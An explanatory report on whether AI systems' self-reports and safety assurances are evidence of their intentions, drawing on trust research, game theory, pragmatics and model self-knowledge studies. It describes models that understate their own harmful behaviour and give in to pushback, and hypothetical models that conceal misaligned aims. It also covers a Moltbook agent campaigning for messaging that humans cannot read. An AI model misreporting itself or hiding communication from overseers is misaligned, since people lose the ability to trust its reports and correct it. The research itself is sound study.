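# How users interpret AI systems' self-reports and safety assurances as evidence of intent

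## Kinds of AI self-report and how trust in them is measured

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most current ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on huge collections of it. A self-report is a statement an AI system makes about itself, for example about its motives, honesty, knowledge, limits or internal processes. A safety assurance is a self-report that the system is harmless, honest or safe, or that it will not do a particular harmful thing.

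Anyone who reads an AI system's statement about itself must judge whether it indicates what the system will do. Most users cannot look inside the system, and the statement takes no effort to produce. Psychologists have long studied how people interpret similar statements from one another, and robotics researchers have studied how people interpret them from machines. Work on AI assistants is newer and borrows many of its concepts and questionnaires from older research on trust.

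### A reassurance on Moltbook

In late January 2026 the technologist Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents may post, though people may read. An agent is an assistant that can also operate software, websites and other tools. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, quoted an early post: "If any humans are reading this: We are not scary. We are just building."

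This looks unprompted to visitors because none of them asked for it, but they cannot tell whether someone else did. Every agent on the site runs from text files that a person writes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the main ones, such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, which set out the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An operator who wants a soothing agent can write that into these files. Operators can also type a direct request, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this alone may account for many of the posts. In the site's first days, a security hole also let people post under any agent's name.

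Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their operators'. Agents on the site wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in disrupts this pattern. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li counts as human-influenced. The measure is rough because uneven timing can have other causes, such as technical trouble, and a score for a whole account cannot show who asked for a particular post. Even an agent that posts at regular intervals works from a file that a person wrote.

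### Five kinds of statement

Self-reports differ in what they assert. A claim of character attributes a lasting trait to the system ("I am honest"). A promise about conduct concerns future behaviour ("I will not pass on what you tell me"). A denial of a bad motive concerns an aim the listener might fear ("I have no wish to harm anyone"). Other self-reports admit limits ("I may have the date wrong") or describe feelings ("I enjoy helping you"). Statements often combine these types. The Moltbook post opens with something close to a denial, then implies that the agents' aims are innocent by describing what they are doing.

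A plainer denial also came from Moltbook, where an agent called Eudaemon_0 insisted that it did not want secrecy while campaigning for encrypted messages between agents that humans could not read. This unsettled some human commentators. *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the site's first weekend, describes it as reassuring that the agent's own user had created the messaging app it favoured. The denial may well have been accurate about the agent, but it left out the fact readers needed, that its user had a product to promote.

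Reports of feelings are hard to check because no outsider can compare the report with the feeling. Astral Codex Ten suggests looking at causes and effects instead. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. If it complains more when the site has many bugs, and later avoids cryptocurrency when its user offers a choice between another such site and a drop-shipping business, then "annoyed" describes something real about its behaviour, whatever one thinks about inner experience. Other self-reports fail much simpler checks. One agent recalled that it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, although agents of its type had existed for only a few weeks.

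The context of a statement matters as well as its wording. "I would not lie to you" is an answer if the user has asked whether the assistant lies, and a defence if the user has accused it of lying. It is unprompted if the user has done neither, for example if they only asked for a soup recipe.

This definition covers only the user's side of the exchange. The request may instead have come from an operator's configuration file or a developer's standing instructions, which the user usually doesn't see, or from training. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes how developers use human feedback and further training to push models towards being honest, helpful and harmless. A model trained this way could plausibly describe itself in those words without further instruction, and it might do so whether or not the training had worked. That possibility bears on the likelihood ratio, which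 compares how probable a statement is from a well-meaning system with how probable it is from an ill-meaning one.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Martin and Mercer define trust as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they expect good intentions or good behaviour from another party. Trustworthiness is whatever makes the other party deserve that trust. A widely used framework divides the judgement of trustworthiness into three parts: ability (whether the other party can do the task), benevolence (whether it means well towards the person relying on it) and integrity (whether it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable).

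In July 2026, Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). The panel displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale for its output. Participants then rated the assistant on scales from 1 to 7, and the averages were 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. They found the assistant much more competent than caring, which a single trust score would not have shown.

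Mao and colleagues found that participants who saw the assistant as more personlike rated its benevolence higher, even after controlling for how intelligent they thought it was. Ratings of ability and integrity showed no reliable link of this kind. These correlations come from one questionnaire, so they cannot show which impression came first.

The five kinds of self-report land on different parts of this framework:

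- "I am honest" is about integrity.
- "I have no wish to harm anyone" is about benevolence, and leaves open whether the system might do harm by mistake.
- A promise involves integrity and ability together. An assistant that promises never to pass on a conversation may have no control over where its developer stores the text.
- An admission of limits lowers the claim to ability on one point and may raise the listener's opinion of the system's integrity.
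- "I enjoy helping you" contains no claim about competence. If it changes any judgement, benevolence is the likeliest.

Most safety assurances concern benevolence and integrity, which are harder for a user to check than ability. A user can test an assistant's ability by asking a question they already know the answer to.

Some researchers doubt that benevolence is part of trust in AI. According to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), trust between people depends on assumptions about motives, whereas trust in AI depends on expectations of consistent performance. Martin and Mercer, who use a four-part version of the framework, think that integrity, competence and consistency apply to AI reasonably well, but that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut. If trust in AI does depend on expected performance, assurances about motives should not affect it, because users never attributed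 motives to the AI.

Mao and colleagues' ratings do not settle the dispute. The average benevolence rating was almost exactly 4, the scale's midpoint, which people who had no opinion or found the question odd would choose. But individual ratings varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.54) and were higher the more personlike the assistant seemed, so at least some participants apparently took the question at face value.

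### Whom the trust is for

A user who trusts an assistant may actually be trusting the company behind it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) treats the assistant and its developer as separate targets of trust. For each, it distinguishes competence from alignment, meaning how well the assistant's or developer's interests, values or incentives fit with the user's. A user may have one of these four kinds of trust without the others. For example, a user may think an assistant is skilled at comparing insurance policies but suspect that its developer earns a commission on one of them. Or the user may believe that the developer means well but has built something unreliable.

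Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. They distinguish reliance, which requires only a prediction from past performance, from trust, which involves beliefs about the other's motives or commitments. Some conclude that trusting an AI system is a category error because it has no motives. One reply, which Manzini and colleagues discuss, is that users' trust in the system derives from their trust in the people who designed or tested it. Another is that many users know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as trust.

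On the derived view, an assistant's claim "I am honest" is a statement about its makers' work, and the makers' record is the natural evidence for it. Manzini and colleagues also report an argument that people who cannot form beliefs about another's motives should rely on outside guarantees, such as certification and law. A system's assurance about itself is not an outside guarantee.

Eudaemon_0 complicates the scheme because it was the operator who set up the agent, not the agent itself or the developer of the underlying model, who had something to promote. Anyone can download and modify open-source agents, so a reader has to consider the operator as well.

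### Scales, money and advice

Researchers most often measure trust by asking participants how much they agree with statements. Mao and colleagues used "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" to measure benevolence and "This AI assistant is honest" to measure integrity. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used "The advisor consistently gave their best answer." Other scales measure attitudes to AI in general. The one in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) includes "AI sometimes deceives people", and a participant can agree with that while still trusting the assistant on their phone.

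Scales also differ in what they measure together. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who look for health information, combined 11 items into one score covering beliefs about AI assistants and intentions to rely on them, share information with them and follow their advice. Readers can't tell from a change in such a score alone which of these changed.

There is decent evidence that trust scales measure something real. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, reports that scores on a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and its three-item short form both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. Scores on the short form also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, although that intention was itself self-reported.

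A second method measures trust through decisions that involve money. In the trust game, for example, one player gives money to a partner, who may keep it. Experimenters can also pay participants according to how well their decisions turn out and see whether advice changes those decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when there was an incentive. Someone who saw only the preference ratings would have overestimated the AI's influence.

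The third method records reliance, which means acting on what a system says or does. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with help from an AI system. For each claim, participants could use the system's verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Such figures show how closely reliance matches the quality of the advice. They therefore come close to measuring calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. A score on a trust scale cannot show this alone, because people may report high trust in a system whether or not it deserves it.

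Warren and colleagues also gave participants a trust questionnaire, so their study can compare stated trust with reliance on the AI. Across all participants, trust scores and use of the AI's verdict correlated at .425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. But the paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups did not differ reliably in trust or reliance, and groups with similar averages cannot each show a negative correlation and together produce a clearly positive one. One set of numbers probably contains a mistake, perhaps a reversed sign. The positive figure fits the study's other results better, since trusting participants relied more on the AI's explanations and less on the source documents, but the inconsistency is a reason to use .425 with caution.

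Even with a sound correlation of that size, the measures could still often disagree, because people follow advice they distrust when they are short of time or have no better option, and they check even trusted advice when checking is easy. In the fact-checking study, participants could open the source documents with one click on the same screen, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that people may also rely on a system to avoid responsibility for a decision. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out a different limitation in records of real conversations, which preserve what a user typed next but show little of the user's private beliefs or later decisions.

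The measures may also reflect different judgements. Whether users accept a fact-checker's verdict depends largely on how able they think it is, so an assistant's statement about its good intentions could raise its benevolence rating without changing whether they rely on its verdicts. Self-reports can also bias questionnaire answers. If an assistant has just said "I am honest" and the next screen asks for agreement with "This AI assistant is honest", some participants may simply repeat the words they have just read. A higher score would then show that they had noticed the statement, but testing whether they believed it would require a choice with something at stake.

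## How much a model's statement about its own intentions is worth as evidence

An AI system's assurance is evidence of good intentions only if systems set to act in the user's interests are more likely to give it than systems set to act against them. "Intentions" here means what a system is set to do, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form, the listener multiplies the odds they started with by the likelihood ratio:

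odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the statement from a well-meaning system ÷ probability of the statement from an ill-meaning system)

Suppose a user thinks an assistant is 90% likely to be well-meaning, or odds of 9 to 1. In the middle of a soup recipe, the assistant adds that it would never deceive them. If 20% of both well-meaning and ill-meaning systems would volunteer this, the odds stay at 9 to 1. If 60% of ill-meaning systems would volunteer it, they are three times as likely to do so as well-meaning ones. The odds then fall to 3 to 1, and the user should now think the assistant 75% likely to be well-meaning.

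In that second case, silence is evidence too. Well-meaning systems say nothing 80% of the time and ill-meaning ones 40% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises the odds that the system is well-meaning to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Among 1,000 such assistants, 900 are well-meaning and 100 are not. If 180 of the well-meaning assistants and 60 of the others give an assurance, 75% of assurances (180 of 240) come from well-meaning assistants. Of the 760 assistants that give none, 720 (about 95%) are well-meaning. The overall share is still 90%, so a user who would become more suspicious on hearing an assurance has to become slightly more confident when there isn't one.

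The percentages are invented, and a different guess reverses the result. A second user may think that ill-meaning systems volunteer an assurance only 5% of the time. For that user the ratio is 4, and the odds rise to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Both users reason correctly from the same sentence, but they disagree about how a deceptive system behaves, and most users have little experience to base that on.

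When a user asks an assistant whether it is safe, almost any assistant will say yes. If 99% of well-meaning systems and 97% of ill-meaning ones do so, the likelihood ratio is about 1.02, and the answer is nearly worthless as evidence. Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a system that has given an assurance once will probably give it again whatever its aims. Multiplying by the same ratio five times therefore counts one piece of evidence five times.

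### When free statements carry information

Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it as costless, nonbinding messages that the listener cannot verify. They argue that such messages are not always worthless, but do not reliably lead to good outcomes.

The first example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer thinks both equally likely and must offer her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If a high-ability Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a low-ability Sally would be overwhelmed in the demanding one, each wants the employer to know the truth, so she tells it and the employer can believe her. Only a high-ability Sally claims high ability, so the claim's likelihood ratio has no upper limit. If instead the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily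 monitor performance, Sally wants that job either way. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the claim carries no information.

In most real cases, the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation and shows that the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

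*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a version that is easy to calculate. The truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a number that is higher by a fixed amount, b. If b is 0.1, the speaker can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A listener who hears the first will guess 0.15, and one who hears the second will guess 0.65. A speaker whose true number is 0.3 would like the listener to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. Speakers with lower numbers do better with the first message and those with higher numbers with the second, so nobody gains by lying. The cut-off is 0.5 − 2b. It falls to 0 when b reaches 0.25, and from then on the speaker can convey nothing.

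By the same logic, an assistant with a slight incentive to overstate its reliability could credibly claim that it is fairly reliable or that it isn't, but not that it is 93% reliable.

Safety assurances look more like Sally's second case, because a system with bad intentions has at least as much to gain from being trusted as one with good intentions. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements about the speaker's plans. A statement is self-signalling if only a speaker who means it would want it believed. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to have dinner together, passes both tests.

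When two people share a project and each gains by slacking, one telling the other "I will put in high effort" is poor evidence of intent for two reasons. The speaker wants the partner to work hard whether or not the speaker plans to, and will still do better by slacking if the partner believes the statement. "I will not harm you" has the same two problems when it comes from an ill-meaning system, which wants the user to believe it and gains more opportunities for harm if the user does.

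A developer's position can be slightly better than this. Suppose a company depends on returning customers, who would leave if they learned that its assistant leaked their conversations. If customers believe the assistant keeps their conversations private, the company has a reason to make sure it does. Its assurance is then self-committing, but still not self-signalling, because the company would want customers to believe it whether or not it was true. Game theorists disagree about such statements. Robert Aumann argued that they are not credible, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that in practice they do a good deal to help people cooperate.

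A purely self-interested speaker can also send one useful kind of message, a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one sells. If the seller says which is better, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an assistant whose only aim was to be used might be believable when it says it is better at writing code than at remembering dates, though a user would learn nothing from "I am good at everything". Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because it depends on the seller having no preference at all between the goods.

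A listener's impression of a speaker's sincerity may be only weak evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) showed 193 people short videos in which students described either a real news event or one they had made up. Viewers could earn money for guessing correctly. They believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones. This gives their belief a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, which would raise the odds that a statement is true from 9 to 1 to 9.7 to 1. Users reading a model's statement lack even the face and voice that these viewers could judge.

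### Assurances with a cost or a check

An assurance is more informative if an ill-meaning speaker would find it hard or impossible to give. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because if well-meaning and ill-meaning speakers can manage it equally well, both will give the assurance and the likelihood ratio will stay at 1.

Suppose a developer signs a contract to pay each customer a large sum if its assistant shares a conversation with anyone else. A developer whose assistant does this routinely can expect to pay, so few such developers would sign. If half of well-meaning developers would sign but only 5% of ill-meaning ones, a well-meaning developer is 10 times as likely to sign. A customer who initially put the odds that the developer is well-meaning at 9 to 1 would then raise them to 90 to 1. The assistant adds no further evidence by repeating the contract's terms.

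Checkable statements work differently. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a class of models in which information is verifiable, so speakers can withhold it but cannot lie. "I have no access to your email" is close to this if the user can see a list of the assistant's permissions. Silence then has a different meaning than in the soup example, because a system that could easily prove something reassuring, and doesn't, gives the user some reason to think it can't.

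A speaker may also commit to how it will report the facts before it knows them. For example, a developer could announce before running a safety test that it will publish the results whatever they are. Wolitzky notes that this kind of commitment allows outcomes that cheap talk cannot produce, because the speaker can no longer choose a message after seeing the facts.

Many people also dislike lying, even when it would benefit them, which gives their assurances more weight as evidence. A language model might have acquired something that works like this dislike, but the user would need evidence of it beyond the model's own claim to be honest.

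### What training does to the ratio

In these theories, a speaker chooses a message to serve its own interests. But a language model may call itself honest simply because its training produced that wording, whether or not the training also made it honest.

A model whose training to be helpful and honest failed may produce the sentence "I'm here to help and would never deceive you" as often as a model whose training worked. This seems a realistic worry because human raters can read and approve a short self-description, but behaviour in rare or lengthy situations is hard to observe. An operator's request for a soothing tone can also make both models produce the sentence at similar rates. As those rates converge, the sentence's likelihood ratio approaches 1, and it gives users less evidence about which kind of model they are using.

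A model's description of itself may not reflect how it behaves. Training a model to be honest could change both together, which would make the description informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether this happens, using 12 model configurations from six developers. They used nine sets of tests covering, among other things, lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. In each set, they measured how often the model behaved in a certain way in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. In one set, for example, a user objected to a correct answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned it in each school or university subject.

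The models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of +0.04 with what they did, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to +0.24. Each model also predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and those answers predicted its own behaviour about as well (+0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better predictor (+0.35), and the average of other models' behaviour was the best (+0.53). The models' answers about themselves seem to describe AI assistants as a class.

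On tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models consistently gave lower figures when the question asked about "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points. On some tests they denied nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a statement such as "I would not" should not count as reassurance.

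The study's main measure is demanding. It tests whether a model knows in which situations it behaves worse, which is slightly different from what most users want to know. A model that truthfully said "I almost never lie" about every situation would score zero, because its prediction never varies. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the assurances were false, though the models did understate harmful behaviour on average. The study could not fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its own tendencies from one that misreports them. Larger and newer models showed no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

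Users may learn more by asking "How often do AI assistants give in when someone pushes back?" than "Do you give in?" In these tests, answers to the first question were about as accurate as answers to the second, and less flattering.

### Reports that change with the wording around them

If a self-report reflects something about the system, it should stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission and gave a new reason each time. The task was impossible, but the models had no way of knowing that. With every action, they also had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

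In the main condition, the models could use a second tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline. It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the second tool had a neutral description and returned a message that the system was running normally. Szeider ran each model ten times in each condition and compared the strain rating the model gave when it used the second tool with the rating it gave at its next action.

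After the supposed reset, ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although no run completed the task. Some further runs separated the tool's description from its reply. In others, the models were told to ignore words such as "strain" and "baseline" and rate only their progress on the task.

| Model | Reset tool | Neutral tool | Reset description, neutral reply | Reset tool, told to ignore its wording |
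|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.48 (few uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −1.12 |

The reset tool's description alone produced about the same drop as the full tool. The tool's reply alone, paired with a plainer description, lowered ratings in three models and had no effect on GPT-5.1. The instruction to ignore the wording failed with Gemini and Grok, though one unusual run probably inflates the Gemini figure. Under that instruction, GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely for a useful comparison, and Opus stopped using it altogether. GPT-5.1's difference between the reset and neutral tools was too small to be statistically reliable.

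The before-and-after comparison has a weakness. The reset tool's description suggested using it when models noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the neutral tool, but this doesn't fully answer the objection because that tool's description didn't link its use to strain. Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence because the timing of tool use matters less. From early to late in a session, Grok's ratings rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and by 1.26 with the reset tool, and the other three models showed differences in the same direction.

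Szeider leaves open what the drop means. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, or the description may have changed something in their processing that they then reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. In either case, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going.

The experiment required models to report strain with every action and did not cover volunteered statements about motives. But if one line in a tool's description can shift what a model says about its present condition, a line in a developer's or operator's instructions could plausibly shift what it says about its aims.

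### Evidence that models know something about themselves

In other experiments, models' self-reports have matched their behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) models on examples of a habit, such as writing insecure code or making risky decisions. The examples contained no explicit description of the habit, but the models could describe it afterwards.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked whether models' awareness of their own behavior extends to being harmful in general. They relied on an earlier finding that training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly across many subjects. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, then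 trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code.

At each stage they measured harm with 320 provocative prompts, counting only the worst of ten responses to each. They also had the models rate themselves on six pairs of traits, such as harmless/harmful and honest/dishonest. Some questions were indirect. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

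Before any of this training, the models scored close to 0 on both measures, on scales from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three sizes, the later scores were:

| Training | Measured harm | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is a much better result than Blandfort and Pawar's, perhaps partly because Vaugrante and colleagues compared models with one another, some of them drastically altered, whereas Blandfort and Pawar looked at whether one model could tell its better situations from its worse ones. The higher figure is relevant to users who wonder whether an assistant is well-meaning, because their question is closer to a comparison between models.

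The second row of the table is less encouraging. The trivia models that had received corrective training scored slightly higher on measured harm than the insecure-code models (0.43 against 0.39), but rated themselves far less harmful (0.14 against 0.36). The corrective training had improved their self-description more than their behaviour. It contained only correct trivia answers and nothing about how the model should describe itself, so this gap can appear even when nobody is trying to make the model sound reassuring.

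Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on bad examples may learn to describe itself as bad in the same way that it learns to give bad advice, without examining itself. This may not matter to a user who only wants to predict the model's behaviour, as long as the description and the behaviour keep changing together. It matters more if someone trains one without the other.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) suggests that such self-descriptions take little to produce. Its experiments induced them with the smallest version of a common fine-tuning add-on, and reproduced the full effect by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The patterns were specific to each domain, so a model that can correctly report a tendency to make risky bets may not be able to report accurately whether it deceives people.

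Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models' self-knowledge by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Researchers told a model that they might insert a "thought" into its internal activity, then sometimes inserted the pattern for a particular concept. Models could sometimes tell that this had happened and name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, detected a pattern for text in capital letters. Because the researchers chose the concept, they could check the model's report against a known fact, which is rarely possible with statements about motives.

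Trials without an inserted concept are essential because without them, a model that always answered yes would seem able to detect inserted concepts. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials have no inserted concept. Even a correct detection can come with invented detail. Claude described the inserted concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that this description may have had no basis in the model's internal state.

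Detecting an active concept is also a different task from predicting one's own conduct, which is what a model does when it says "I would never deceive you." Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might manage the first and fail at the second. The inserted concept is present in the same computation that produces the report, while a tendency to lie in certain situations is spread through the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and may not be present in any single computation.

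None of these experiments tested a model that had a reason to hide its aims. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport itself even if it could detect its own misalignment. The odds calculation shows that such deception would mostly weaken the evidence from claims of harmlessness. Suppose that 99% of well-meaning models describe themselves as harmless. Half of the ill-meaning models conceal their aims and also say "harmless" 99% of the time, while the other half are as candid as the fine-tuned models and say it 40% of the time. Then 69.5% of ill-meaning models claim to be harmless, and the claim raises the odds that a model is well-meaning from 9:1 to only about 13:1, or from 90% to 93%.

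An admission of being harmful would be far more informative. The well-meaning models make one 1% of the time and the ill-meaning ones 30.5% of the time, so it would lower the user's confidence that the model is well-meaning from 90% to about 23%. This depends on well-meaning models rarely making such admissions by mistake. If role-play or a leading question led 20% of them to make one, the user's confidence would fall only to about 86%.

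## Why denying what nobody alleged can create suspicion

In the soup example, an assurance lowered the user's confidence because the user thought systems with bad intentions were more likely to volunteer one. Few people estimate such percentages, but they can reach the same suspicion by wondering why anyone would say such a thing.

### The missing question

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and divided this expectation into four groups of rules, or maxims. Under these maxims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), try to say what is true (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

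Listeners use these maxims to infer what speakers leave unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on petrol and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver assumes it is open.

People try hard to work out what a speaker means, even when the words have no established meaning. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, describes an experiment that asked German students for their opinion of an "educational contribution", which the researchers had invented. Some students had just answered a question about American tuition fees, and others had answered one about Swedish government payments to students. The second group liked the "contribution" more, because each group had used the earlier question to infer what the term meant.

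Now suppose a user asks an assistant for a lentil soup recipe, and after the cooking time the assistant adds, "I am not trying to deceive you." The user might reason like this:

1. The assistant has given me what I asked for, so it is probably still trying to help, and this sentence should have a purpose too.
2. The sentence isn't about soup, so its purpose must be something else.
3. It should tell me something new, but I already took it for granted that the recipe was honest.
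4. People usually deny things that somebody has claimed or might believe. I haven't claimed this, and it hadn't crossed my mind.
5. So somebody else must have thought that the assistant might be deceiving me.

When an assistant denies deceiving a user who never accused it, the user has to guess who raised the idea. The assistant may have mistaken the user for a suspicious person, other users may have accused it of lying, or its developer may worry about deception in general. More alarmingly, the assistant may have considered deceiving the user. The denial fits all of these explanations, so the user will choose among them largely based on what they already believe about AI systems. A user who settles on the last one will expect such denials mainly from deceptive systems, and will therefore treat the denial as evidence of deception.

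This inference differs from taking an ordinary hint. The course handout *Grice's System* lists Grice's steps for working out an implied meaning. They start much as the user's reasoning does, by noting that the speaker has said something and that there is no reason to think they have stopped cooperating. But Grice also required that the speaker intend the listener to reach the implied conclusion, or at least be willing to let them. The person who mentions the petrol station wants the driver to conclude that it is open. An assistant that denies deceiving a user presumably doesn't want the user to conclude that it had deception in mind. The user is guessing why the assistant included the denial, so the assistant can't easily cancel the suspicion by clarifying what it meant, and adding "I don't mean to suggest that I considered it" would make matters worse.

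A denial may also lead the listener to reconsider what came before. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that when speakers deny having hinted at something, listeners reconstruct the context in which they interpreted the original remark. The soup user has only the recipe, not an earlier hint, but might still reread it and wonder about the quantity of salt.

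There is good evidence that listeners assume speakers have grounds for what they bring up. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recruited 155 male students to judge women who had taken part in recorded interviews. The interviewer asked each woman questions suited to an outgoing person, such as what she would do to liven up a party, or questions suited to a shy one. Some of the men heard only the questions. They rated the women from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more outgoing, and gave an average of 4.98 after the outgoing questions and 3.77 after the shy ones. Men who heard no interview gave an average of 4.40.

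The men who heard only the questions recognised that the questions were biased, but still used them as evidence about a woman whose answers they had not heard. Swann and colleagues think the men assumed the interviewer knew something about her. Schwarz reports a similar result for innuendo in the media, where a question such as "Is Jane using drugs?" can leave people believing that she is. Schwarz suggests that the same considerations apply to denials.

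### Denials in newspapers and reference books

In *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*, Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992) had participants read statements, supposedly from newspapers or reference volumes, that either affirmed or denied a proposition. When participants already assumed that a proposition was false, reading a denial of it strengthened their belief that it was true. This is a boomerang effect, in which a message moves belief away from what it asserts. Participants also believed more strongly in related propositions that could have supported the denied one, as if they had started to work out why somebody might think it was true.

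Denials in newspapers raised belief in a proposition nearly as much as affirmations did. Readers' expectations of the source plausibly explain this. Newspapers print what is news, so a denial suggests that people have been making the claim. Reference books record many facts that nobody disputes, so a denial in one gives readers less reason to think that anyone has made the claim. An assistant's denial in the middle of a recipe seems closer to a denial in a newspaper, while the same sentence on a help page listing what the assistant does and doesn't do would seem closer to one in a reference book.

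Affirmations could backfire too. Participants who already assumed that a proposition was true believed it less after reading an affirmation of it. Replacing "I am not trying to deceive you" with "I am being honest with you" therefore may not solve the problem, because the user can still wonder why the assistant raised the subject.

Positive wording may help when a rumour is already in circulation. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Backfire Effect* (2011) compared two possible headlines, "I am not a Muslim, Obama says" and "I am a Christian, Obama says", and concluded from research on political misinformation that the second was probably more persuasive. Many readers had already heard the rumour, so they would have understood why Obama was talking about his religion, whereas the soup user has heard no rumour about the recipe.

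One of Gruenfeld and Wyer's results fits poorly with the five-step account. When they explicitly asked participants to consider the implications of the statements, the denials no longer had an effect. If the suspicion came from careful reasoning, more thought should have strengthened it. Readers may make the inference quickly and drop it once they examine it, or the instruction may have shifted participants' attention from why somebody had printed the statement to what it asserted. On either explanation, the five steps describe the logic of the inference but probably not how most readers think.

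*Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!* (Wagner-Egger and Gygax, 2018) built on this experiment. Participants rated the plausibility of 24 newspaper statements, eight of them related to conspiracy theories. They saw the statements first without a source, then attributed to a serious newspaper or a less credible one, such as a free paper. Wagner-Egger and Gygax report effects linked to how informative the statements were and discuss them in terms of the boomerang effect.

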